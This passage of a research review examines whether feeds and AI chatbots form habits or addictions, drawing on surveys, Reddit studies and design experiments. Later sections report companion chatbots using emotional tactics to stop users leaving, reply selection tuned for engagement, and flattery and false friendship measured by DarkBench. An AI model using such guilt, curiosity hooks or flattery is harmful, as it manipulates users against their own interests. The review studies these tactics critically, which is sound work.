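This result is less impressive because everyone in the sample had already used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three different chatbots. Half had used it for more than a year. The sample therefore excluded people who tried it for a week and got bored. The paper is also inconsistent about what the 108 had given up. It describes them in one place as having stopped using Character.AI, and in others as no longer using chatbots at all. The difference matters because someone who switched to ChatGPT for the same late-night conversations would have quit Character.AI but kept the habit.

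The other difficulty is that only 37% of the first sample returned. The share of original users still on Character.AI after a year could be anywhere from 28%, if all of the missing people had quit, to 91%, if none had. Neither extreme is likely. About 700 of the 743 missing people were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, and leaving a survey website doesn't imply leaving Character.AI. But heavier users were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. The researchers used people's first answers to estimate each person's chance of returning and adjusted the results to match, which helps only as far as those answers explain who went missing.

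### Who kept using it

People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later. For each additional standard deviation of intensity, the odds of continuing were 1.95 times as high. If a user of average intensity had a 75% chance of continuing, someone one standard deviation above average would have a chance of about 85%, and someone one standard deviation below would have a chance of about 61%.

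Having companionship as a main purpose made no clear difference to whether people kept using the chatbots (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.81 to 1.31), and neither did willingness to confide in them. This seems to conflict with the idea that attachment keeps people using chatbots more than ordinary enjoyment does.

The seven items on the intensity scale covered more than time and frequency. They included how sorry people would be if the chatbots disappeared and whether they felt out of touch after a while without them. Those are close to signs of attachment, so the conflict is smaller than it would be if the scale measured only time and frequency. A person who came for entertainment and grew fond of a character would score high on intensity and zero on companionship as a main purpose. The result shows only that people's stated reasons for using chatbots don't predict whether they keep using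 them, not that attachment doesn't matter.

People who had mainly come for companionship used the chatbots more intensively a year later. But this link disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from how people described their chatbots instead of from their stated main purpose, so it is not very reliable.

The table shows answers to the individual items, which give a sense of how strong these habits were. All answers are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

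| Statement about the chatbots | Average at the start | Average a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to them is part of my everyday activity | 4.50 | 4.12 |
| They have become part of my daily routine | 4.45 | 3.93 |
| I feel out of touch when I haven't talked to them for a while | 3.54 | 2.72 |
| I would be sorry if they were no longer available | 4.97 | 4.46 |
| I am proud to tell people I use them | 4.03 | 2.84 |

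Even at the start, the average user only mildly agreed that the chatbots were part of their routine, and mildly disagreed that they felt out of touch without them. Average reported use was between the options for 10 to 30 minutes and 31 to 60 minutes a day, and it was lower a year later.

All of these averages fell over the year, whereas one would expect them to rise if users were forming a stronger habit. However, the first column covers everyone, and the second covers only people who came back. Heavier users were less likely to return, so the averages could have fallen without anyone changing. The researchers would need to compare the same people at both times to find out how much of the drop was real.

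The well-being results are weaker than the word "sustained" in the paper's summary might suggest. How intensively people used chatbots at the start didn't directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and current use. People who were still using the chatbots intensively had lower well-being, which produced an indirect link of −0.03. This means that a person one standard deviation above average in early intensity would be expected to have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower by this route. The researchers measured current use and current well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have kept using the chatbots more. Heavier users also reported spending less time with other people in person, which may be part of the explanation.

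### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Repeated surveys can help show which came first. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year, about four months apart. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

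People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next. People who reported more social use also tended to feel more isolated four months later.

On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn described their analysis as exploratory and urged caution. Something they didn't measure, such as a slow decline in health, could also have increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

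Social use of chatbots did not increase on average over the year. If using chatbots made people want to use them more, we might expect regular users to increase their use over time, though new users who lost interest could have hidden such a rise. After a breakup, people had lower social connection but did not use chatbots more. This suggests that a lasting sense of isolation affects chatbot use more than losing someone does.

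### Why lasting use may not be a habit

People who use something heavily one year often use it heavily the next, but this doesn't by itself show habit, because they may simply still need it. Someone with poor eyesight wears glasses every day for decades because they still can't see without them, and would soon stop if surgery corrected their sight.

The same could be true of chatbots. If half the people in a study were lonely in both years, they might talk to a chatbot for 40 minutes a day for company, while the others talked to one for 10. Early use would then predict later use perfectly, even if nobody had formed a habit and everyone made a fresh decision every evening. A researcher who knew how lonely people were could adjust for this, but people also differ in their jobs, sleep, taste for fiction and many other ways that surveys don't measure.

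High rates of daily use don't prove that either feeds or chatbots are habit-forming. A person who scrolls every night may be meeting a lasting need, as may a person who talks to Replika every night. In Gallup's survey, six in ten young people often or always scrolled through online content when they were lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person.

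Two details of the Character.AI follow-up offer weak evidence about which explanation is right. People who came for companionship were no more likely to stay than others, as one might expect them to be if a need for company kept people there. But entertainment can be a lasting need too. People who had used the app for longer were also no more likely to continue, once the researchers had allowed for how intensively people used it. This counts against habit, which grows with repetition, but intensity may already have captured any habit that the longer-standing users had formed.

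Folk and Dunn's results allow for a middle case, in which loneliness leads people to chatbots and chatbots make them slightly lonelier. Chatbot use would then help maintain the loneliness that brings people back. This would look like a habit from the outside, since use would continue for years and perhaps grow. But users would still be seeking relief each time, and would stop if they found better company.

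The two explanations lead to different predictions about people whose circumstances improve. Someone who used a companion app out of loneliness should use it less after making close friends, while someone with a habit should keep opening it at the usual time, at least for a while. Researchers could look for such people in surveys like Folk and Dunn's and check how quickly their use falls. They would also need to know when people open the app, because frequency alone doesn't distinguish someone who always opens it when they get into bed from someone who opens it whenever they feel low.

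## Surveys of symptoms and users' accounts of addiction

Usage records show how often someone opens an app, but not whether they have been trying to stop, so researchers usually ask people about symptoms of addiction. A few have also studied internet forum posts by people who believe they are addicted.

### Six symptoms

Most of the questionnaires draw on the components model of addiction, which the psychologist Mark Griffiths published in 2005. It lists six symptoms. Suppose a student is addicted to TikTok. She thinks about it during lectures (salience) and needs longer and longer sessions to get the same enjoyment (tolerance). She opens it to feel better when she is upset (mood modification) and gets irritable when she can't (withdrawal). Her coursework suffers and she argues with her parents about it (conflict). Each time she cuts down, she soon goes back to her old level of use (relapse).

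The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which Zsila and colleagues used in their Hungarian survey, has six statements based on these symptoms. One is "I felt an urge to use social media more and more". People rate each statement from 1 (never) to 5 (always), so totals run from 6 to 30.

Some researchers doubt that all six symptoms separate people with a problem from people without one. Someone who has just taken up the guitar may think about it all day and play for longer every week without having a problem, though conflict and relapse are harder to attribute to enthusiasm.

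Many researchers studying chatbots reused older questionnaires. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, four used versions of a Bergen scale. Others adapted questions about smartphones, computers or mobile apps, and one borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

This saves time, but it partly decides the answer in advance. A questionnaire about the symptoms of gambling addiction can show how many of them a chatbot user has, but not whether they are the symptoms that matter with chatbots. Dagnino and colleagues point out that it may miss people who have come to prefer a chatbot's company to that of other people. Gambling researchers had no reason to ask about this, since slot machines don't offer company.

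### When a useful tool scores as an addiction

One questionnaire on AI dependence includes the statement "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A student might agree simply because asking ChatGPT is quicker than reading five websites. Dagnino and colleagues note that people also rely on calculators and search engines, and always preferring a calculator for long division would not suggest addiction.

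Another scale, which five of the reviewed studies used, counts "fear of personal obsolescence" as part of dependence on AI. A translator who worries that AI will take her job could therefore score as more dependent on it, even if she avoids using it.

Adding up the answers can also hide the difference between reliance and harm. On a chatbot questionnaire that works like the Bergen scale, a programmer might answer 4 to four items because she often thinks about her assistant, uses it more each month, turns to it when a deadline worries her and feels uneasy when it is down. She might answer 1 on relapse and conflict because she has never tried to stop and her work has improved. Her total would be 18, the same as for someone who answers 3 to every item, including those on failed attempts to cut down and trouble at work.

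Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, surveyed 803 Turkish undergraduates. They measured salience (how large a place AI had in a student's day), reliance on AI for tasks, use of AI to manage mood, and impairment. Students who used AI every day scored highest on all four, but frequency of use predicted salience better than impairment, accounting for 7.4% of the variation in salience and only 1.8% of the variation in impairment. Reliance and impairment were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.34.

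Questionnaires modelled on addiction measure something besides how useful AI is to people. In the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, people with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety tended to score higher. Most of these studies surveyed people only once, and more than half used university students, so they are poor evidence of cause and effect or of how most adults use AI.

Researchers improved on single surveys by questioning Chinese adolescents twice, a semester apart. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review by the psychiatrist Octavian Vasiliu, reports that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. Using AI to escape bad feelings or for social contact helped explain the link, but using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not. Among these adolescents,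 dependence on AI looks more like a sign of existing distress than a cause of it.

### No official diagnosis

Psychiatrists rely mainly on two manuals to decide what counts as a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Neither manual includes an addiction to social media or to chatbots.

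Vasiliu proposes four provisional signs of problematic chatbot use: failed attempts to control it; damage to work, study or social life; reliance on it to manage emotions; and continued use despite knowing about the harm. He doesn't present these as criteria for a new disorder. Heavy chatbot use may often be a way of coping with some other problem. He found no tested treatment for heavy use.

In one case from his review, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression had ChatGPT play an idol he admired. He ended up with five virtual lovers, all based on her, and talked to them for about two hours a day. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters who behaved like caring sisters and dropped romantic themes. He gradually improved over the next ten days.

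Two hours a day is less than many people spend on social media, so the time alone would not have revealed the problem. The man also improved without giving up chatbots, which suggests the romance mattered more than the technology. But the case covers only one patient over ten days, and his obsession with the idol might have faded anyway.

### What people on Reddit describe

Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and kept 334 in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. They could assign 224 of these to one of three main types.

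The largest group, with 125 entries, was about role-play. These users were absorbed in stories they created with chatbots, sometimes with a large cast of characters, and often preferred those stories to their own lives. In 22 entries, people described a history of daydreaming so much that it interfered with daily life. Chatbots made the daydreams more vivid because the characters could now answer.

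Another 86 entries were by people who had become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and loneliness came up often. The remaining 13 were by users who kept asking for information long after they had meant to stop. Some told themselves they were being productive.

The table below gives the share of entries that mentioned each symptom, among the 197 that mentioned any. The third type has no column of its own because only nine of its entries mentioned symptoms.

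| Symptom | All types (197 entries) | Role-play (83) | Companionship (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 55% | 66% | 47% |
| Conflict | 32% | 34% | 33% |
| Trouble managing emotions | 24% | 17% | 36% |
| Relapse | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Withdrawal | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Mood modification | 14% | 13% | 19% |

These figures probably understate how many of the writers had each symptom, because nobody asked them about all six. Someone who wrote about failing an exam may also have had withdrawal symptoms but not mentioned them.

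Tolerance is missing from the table because Shen and colleagues didn't find it in its usual form. Some people spent more time with chatbots, but more often they opened more conversations at once or used chatbots for more purposes. Shen and colleagues suggest that this broadening may be a kind of tolerance. It could equally be that people discovered chatbots were useful for more than they first thought.

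The design feature users blamed most often was the ability to customise characters and stories to suit themselves exactly (22 entries). Others mentioned constant agreement and praise (13), or felt that the product played on their emotions (11). For example, when users tried to delete their Character.AI accounts, a message warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". These complaints show which features users noticed, but not whether people would have used the chatbot less without them.

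### What helped them stop

Among the 79 entries that rated a way of stopping, the most common method was to cut down or quit, often by deleting the app. It helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still couldn't stop.

Replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to work better, especially for role-play. In 18 of 19 entries, people found it helpful to take up a hobby or something close to role-play, such as writing stories or playing with other people online. Spending more time with friends helped all four companionship users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-play users.

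If these differences are real, the chatbots were meeting different needs, and a substitute helped when it met the same need. That fits the argument that lasting use may reflect a lasting need as well as a habit. But the numbers are tiny, and people who have found something that works may be more likely to write about it.

One user thought that AI had harmed their attention more than Instagram, Reddit or YouTube had, because of the unmatched variety of new responses. For people who ask endless questions, a chatbot may therefore be more like a feed than one would expect from its reliable replies.

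### Teenagers on Character.AI

Researchers at Drexel University studied 318 Reddit posts by teenagers about Character.AI for *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025). One teenager used the app at home, during breaks and at lunch, and had skipped classes for it. Another couldn't stay off the site for more than an hour. Some had given up hobbies or seen their grades fall. One had started using it while depressed after a breakup.

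Many of these teenagers knew they had a problem and wanted to change, but didn't know how. Some were also embarrassed, and one dreaded having to tell future friends what the conversations had been about. Embarrassment could push a teenager to quit or make it harder to ask anyone offline for help.

Disappointing replies didn't always drive people away. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes a user whose chatbots kept making unwanted advances on their character. The user sometimes edited the advances out of the messages. Being able to fix the replies may have kept this user going, as it may for users who reword a request after a poor answer.

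### What the posts can and can't establish

Posts like these are good evidence that some users feel addicted to chatbots, and they provide some of the evidence of harm that critics of the term "AI addiction" found missing. A teenager who skips school to use Character.AI and asks strangers how to stop is describing real harm, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it addiction. The posts also describe experiences that a questionnaire borrowed from gambling research would not cover, such as the urge to continue an unfinished story.

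These accounts can't show how common the experience is. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and those who use them without trouble have little reason to write about it on a forum for people who want to quit. The sizes of the three groups also don't show how common each kind of addiction is. Role-play may be the largest group because its fans are active on Reddit, while someone who asks ChatGPT too many questions may never think of it as an addiction.

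Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and looked for posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, which helps explain why the symptoms matched those definitions. A similar search for posts about TikTok would probably turn up much the same symptoms, so the match is weak evidence that chatbots are especially addictive.

### Feeling addicted to Instagram

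Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 American adults to find out how often people are wrong about being addicted, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). Their first study surveyed 380 people who used Instagram at least monthly. Nautilus reports that 18% felt at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms consistent with addiction. The researchers measured symptoms with an Instagram version of the Bergen scale, according to Net Influencer's *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media*.

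Two percent of 380 is about eight people, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%. The gap between 2% and 18% is too wide to be due to sampling error, though its size depends on the cutoff the researchers used for addiction. The gap is also consistent with the TikTok experiment, in which self-described addicts didn't clearly work harder than other users for time on the app.

Anderson and Wood concluded that most excessive use is habit rather than addiction. A low addiction score alone doesn't show that use is habitual, since someone who scrolls for an hour because they enjoy it would also score low, so the researchers asked people how mindless their use felt. Their answers are more direct evidence of habit, but people don't always notice their own habits, as when a smoker lights a cigarette without realizing it.

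The word "addiction" may do some harm. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* reports that Anderson and Wood linked the word to a weaker sense of control and more blame for overuse. If this also applies to chatbots, a teenager who decides on Reddit that they are addicted may find it harder to believe they can stop.

### Which social media users report symptoms

Hours of use barely predicted symptoms in the Hungarian survey. The best predictors were how much people posted and commented and how often they compared themselves with others. Together with distress and the other factors in Zsila and colleagues' model, these predictors accounted for 58% of the variation in symptoms.

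Passive use, such as reading other people's discussions, didn't predict symptoms once the researchers controlled for other factors. This suggests that the social side of social media, rather than the endless feed, makes it addictive. But reading discussions differs from swiping through short videos, and the survey didn't separate TikTok from other platforms. Loneliness didn't predict symptoms either, although it often does in studies of chatbots.

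In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, young people's logged use also had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.32 with their scores for problematic use. One of the problematic-use scores correlated more strongly with depression, at 0.48. People who are depressed may lose control of their use more easily, or may judge the same amount of use more harshly.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Published estimates of addiction or problematic use vary enormously, as the table below shows.

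| Product | People surveyed | Share classed as having a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 380 American adults | About 2% at risk of addiction |
| Social media | 1,005 Germans aged 10 to 17 | 6.6% "pathological", another 21.5% "risky" |
| Online video | The same young Germans | 4.0% "pathological", another 21.4% "risky" |
| AI | 5,057 Chinese adolescents, 3,843 of them a semester later | 17.1% dependent, then 24.2% |
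| Generative AI | 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates | 32.7% with addictive patterns |

These figures are several times higher for AI than for social media, but they are hard to compare because the researchers used different questionnaires on people of different ages in different countries. The Chinese survey, for instance, used five questions adapted from a smartphone scale. The rise from 17.1% to 24.2% in that survey may also partly reflect who dropped out, since about a quarter of the adolescents didn't answer the second time.

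The German figures come from *Zwischen Fortnite, TikTok und ChatGPT* (Wiedemann, Busch and colleagues, 2026) and depend heavily on the cut-off. To count as pathological, a young person had to report both a loss of control and resulting harm, such as worse grades. The risky group met only some of the criteria. Counting both groups raises the rate for social media from 6.6% to 28.1%. Zsila and colleagues warn that the Bergen scale isn't suitable for estimating rates of addiction, because its designers didn't intend it for diagnosis.

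The German survey also covered feeds and chatbots in the same people, but it measured symptoms of disorder for social media and online video, and only trust and attachment for chatbots. Of the 644 who used chatbots, 87% never missed the chatbot when they weren't using it, and only 1.4% missed it often or very often, which suggests strong attachment is rare at this age. The 1.4% isn't comparable with the 6.6% for social media, because missing something is at most one symptom, and the survey had no question about missing TikTok.

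Problems with different products tend to occur together. In the German survey, 16.3% had risky or pathological use of both social media and online video, compared with about 7% if the two were unrelated. Some of this overlap arises because TikTok can count as either, depending on whether someone comments or only watches. For chatbots, Shen and colleagues cite a study in which dependence was moderately correlated with dependence on smartphones and the internet, and Dagnino and colleagues found one that linked compulsive AI use to internet and gaming addiction.

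Correlations between chatbot problems and social media problems suggest that some people are prone to losing control of whatever they use most, so a high rate of chatbot problems in one group may partly reflect who happened to be in it. The correlations can't show which product causes more trouble, just as a correlation between brothers' and sisters' heights can't show which are taller.

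## Experiments that change the design of a feed or a chatbot

Experiments that change one feature for some users but not others can separate a product's effects on people from differences in who uses it, which surveys can't easily do. Companies routinely run such tests, and outside researchers have managed to run a few.

### How each product learns to hold attention

Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicking, commenting or watching to the end. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which they wrote after a workshop with people from seven platforms. For each post, software estimates how likely the user is to click, like or comment. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

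Suppose a feed gives a click a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5. A holiday photograph with a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.35. A political argument with a 20% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a comment scores 0.45, so the feed shows it first even though people are less likely to click on it. Real systems often add hundreds of other terms, including penalties for clickbait.

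What a feed is designed to predict can affect how much people use it in the long run. In 2012, YouTube began maximising watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Companies typically test a change for only a week or two before launching it, so they can easily mistake a short-lived gain for a lasting one.

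A chatbot's makers have to influence what it writes, because it has no posts to sort. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) summarises the standard approach. People rank several replies to the same message, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their rankings. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

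The people ranking replies judge one answer at a time, so this method favours replies that please immediately, whether or not anyone comes back the next day. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method can teach a chatbot to flatter people even if nobody at the company wanted that. A company can also select replies directly for longer conversations or more return visits, as the companion app company Chai Research did in 2023.

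### Feeds without ranking

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from feeds ranked by engagement to feeds that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. Over three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

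Someone who used to spend an hour a day on Facebook would therefore spend about 48 minutes. That is a large effect for a single change, but it also means most of the time people spent on Facebook didn't depend on the ranking. The result may not apply to TikTok, because the latest posts from friends and pages could fill a Facebook user's feed in 2020, whereas the newest videos from strangers would probably bore nearly everyone.

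The effect also seems to build slowly. In Facebook's own earlier test, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. None of these tests compared pure ranking with no ranking, because chronological feeds usually keep some quality filters.

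People who spend longer on a ranked feed don't necessarily like it more. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) raises the possibility that people scroll automatically and would choose differently if they stopped to think. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, observed in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they get closer to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them.

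Changing what the ranking favours has had much smaller effects than removing it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the alternatives reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by 19 seconds on X. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being. The extension worked on the 30 to 50 posts that each platform had ranked highest, so people still got much of the benefit of the original ranking.

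Experiments with video recommendations have had mixed results. *WatchLens* (2026) kept the main feed and the pool of videos the same and changed only the recommendations on the page where a video plays. People watched for longer when those recommendations resembled the current video. But in *SwitchTube* (2026), 46 people tried different versions of a YouTube app for a week each. Their median time was 117 minutes with a version built around recommendations and 145 minutes with one built around searching. They typically watched 87 minutes of YouTube a day on their phones, so the study app probably captured only a small part of their viewing.

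### Autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling

A company could remove autoplay without changing what it recommends. Netflix normally starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes a trial with 76 regular viewers, half of whom turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Those who turned it off watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the other half, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter.

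Netflix viewers with autoplay turned off also took about 24 seconds longer between programmes, which may have been enough time to decide to go to bed. The time between sessions didn't change, so autoplay kept people watching once they had started but didn't bring them back any sooner. Netflix isn't a social media feed, and TikTok repeats a video until the viewer swipes. The trial therefore shows that a small pause can shorten a viewing session, but not how much time a similar change would save on TikTok.

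In *Beyond the Buzz*, a study of 205 people by Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025), a week without notifications changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they used them. People felt that their checking was less habitual, although the phone records showed no such change, and they worried more about missing something. Perhaps many people already check so often that they hardly need a prompt. A week may also be too short to show an effect, given how slowly people responded to chronological feeds.

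Endless scrolling is harder to study by removal, because a feed that ends is a rather different product. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) explains that designers suspect endless scrolling prolongs sessions because new posts appear automatically, so people can continue with almost no physical or mental effort. Instead of removing it, researchers often add obstacles. In *Can't Stop* (2026), 104 people spent a week with interruptions, including a semi-transparent layer over the video, that grew stronger until about three and a half minutes into scrolling. A trial like this can show which obstacle helps people stop, but not how long they would have scrolled if the feed had ended.

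### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Chai's app lets people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues started with a small open model given extra training on novels. The model wrote four possible replies to each user message, and a reward model chose which one to send.

The researchers trained the reward model on 50 million partial conversations, judging each reply by what the user did next. One version learned to predict whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one. A third predicted both. They then gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

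| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would normally have returned on day 30, the best version would have brought back 13.

The version that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in return visits. Replies that satisfied people produced twice that gain, though they barely lengthened conversations. YouTube had a similar experience with clicks and watch time. A company that wants regular users may do better by giving them good answers than by prolonging each conversation.

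Explicit ratings were less effective. Reward models trained on the stars that users gave to replies lengthened conversations by 1% to 10%, probably because 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, which left the models little to learn from. Delaying every reply by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. This is consistent with delay weakening a reward, though users may simply find slow software annoying.

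Chai's trial is most useful as evidence that a company can get more people to come back by changing only which replies they see. It doesn't show that users formed a habit, since they may have returned more often because the replies were better. The chatbot was also very weak by current standards, so the same method might achieve less with a model whose replies are already good.

### When a companion resists a goodbye

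Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, so the software can detect when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps use that moment. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now".

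In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss or implied that the companion would suffer. Some characters pretended to hold the user back physically. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

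Chai's rate was low even though the company had openly selected replies for engagement two years earlier. Either its methods had changed, or selecting for return visits doesn't necessarily produce clingy goodbyes. Companions on some apps also play fictional characters, and a user may have asked for a possessive one. The audit used popular characters on three of the apps, so its rates partly reflect which characters people like.

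De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, then choose and send a goodbye message. Some got a friendly farewell, and others got one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and they didn't know they would be paid for staying.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
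|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint at something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that a chatbot's reply to a user's goodbye can increase engagement by up to 14 times. The figure is so large partly because people who got a friendly farewell hardly stayed at all. The most effective reply, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people for less than a minute and a half longer than a friendly farewell did, and they wrote an average of only 17 words in that time.

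### Anger, curiosity and politeness

The researchers asked everyone how they had felt right after the companion's reply, then tested which feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained it when the companion hinted at something left to say. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, since an angry retort takes only a few seconds to write. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement.

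The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. The person was polite in 43%, curious in 31% and hostile in 15%, with some conversations counted in more than one group. One person whom the chatbot had just "grabbed by the arm" offered to talk again after eight that evening. These people were following the ordinary rules of conversation, which make it rude to walk away from someone who is still speaking. People don't feel rude when they close TikTok in the middle of a video, so these rules don't keep them on a feed.

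A second experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed the role of curiosity. The companion's hint raised people's curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left their expected enjoyment of continuing at about 57. The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on attachment, at least not the little that can form in that time. Guilt might matter much more to someone who has talked to the same Replika for two years and feels responsible for it.

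Staying to hear one more thing, without expecting to enjoy it, only superficially resembles the wanting without liking seen in addiction. The person is satisfied or disappointed within a minute, whereas the wanting in addiction can last for years.

Some of these tactics may weaken a habit. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 74 after pretended restraint and 70 after the plea. The hint, which had kept people longest, scored 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell, so a company would have most reason to keep that tactic. However, these people were imagining an app they had never used, and might not have left a companion they were fond of.

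### Flattery, and whether people notice

General-purpose assistants can also behave in ways that encourage people to stay. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and used other AI models to judge the replies. One kind, called user retention, was trying to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of the relevant replies, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy, meaning dishonesty that reinforces the user's beliefs, appeared in only 13%.

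The prompts were meant to provoke this behaviour, so the 77% figure is weak evidence of how often it occurs in everyday conversations. The models date from 2024 or earlier. A warm reply to a lonely person could also count as user retention even if it did nothing to make that person return. The audit of companion apps is better evidence of how common manipulation is, because it tested working products with ordinary goodbyes.

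Shi and colleagues showed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, pairs of replies to the same message, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one objected when a chatbot steered a role-play with a child towards sex, and 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations. Only 19 noticed replies padded to prolong the conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery.

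People probably notice even less in ordinary use, when they have no neutral reply to compare with the flattering one and nobody is asking about manipulation. Some participants mistook the flattery for politeness. One found a reply that praised a user for giving up medication "heart-warming". A few recognised a tactic but still preferred the reply because it was comforting or entertaining.

The four-week British trial can't show whether flattery itself makes people return, because its warmer chatbots also flattered people more. Verplanck's experiments on conversation give some reason to doubt that it does, since approval didn't make people talk more. A better test would compare two equally warm versions of a chatbot, one of them without unearned praise, and count how many people came back to each after a month.

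### Could a company remove what holds people?

The table below lists the main results. The experiments used different measures, so the table indicates what kind of effect each feature has but does not rank the features.

| Change | Effect on time or length of use | Effect on returning |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first (Guess and colleagues) | 20% less time on Facebook, 10% less on Instagram | Lower in platforms' own long-term tests |
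| Autoplay off, on Netflix | 21 fewer minutes a day | No change in time between sessions |
| Notifications off (Dekker and colleagues) | No change | No change in checking |
| Replies selected for both outcomes (Irvine and colleagues) | Conversations 17% longer | 30% more users on day 30 |
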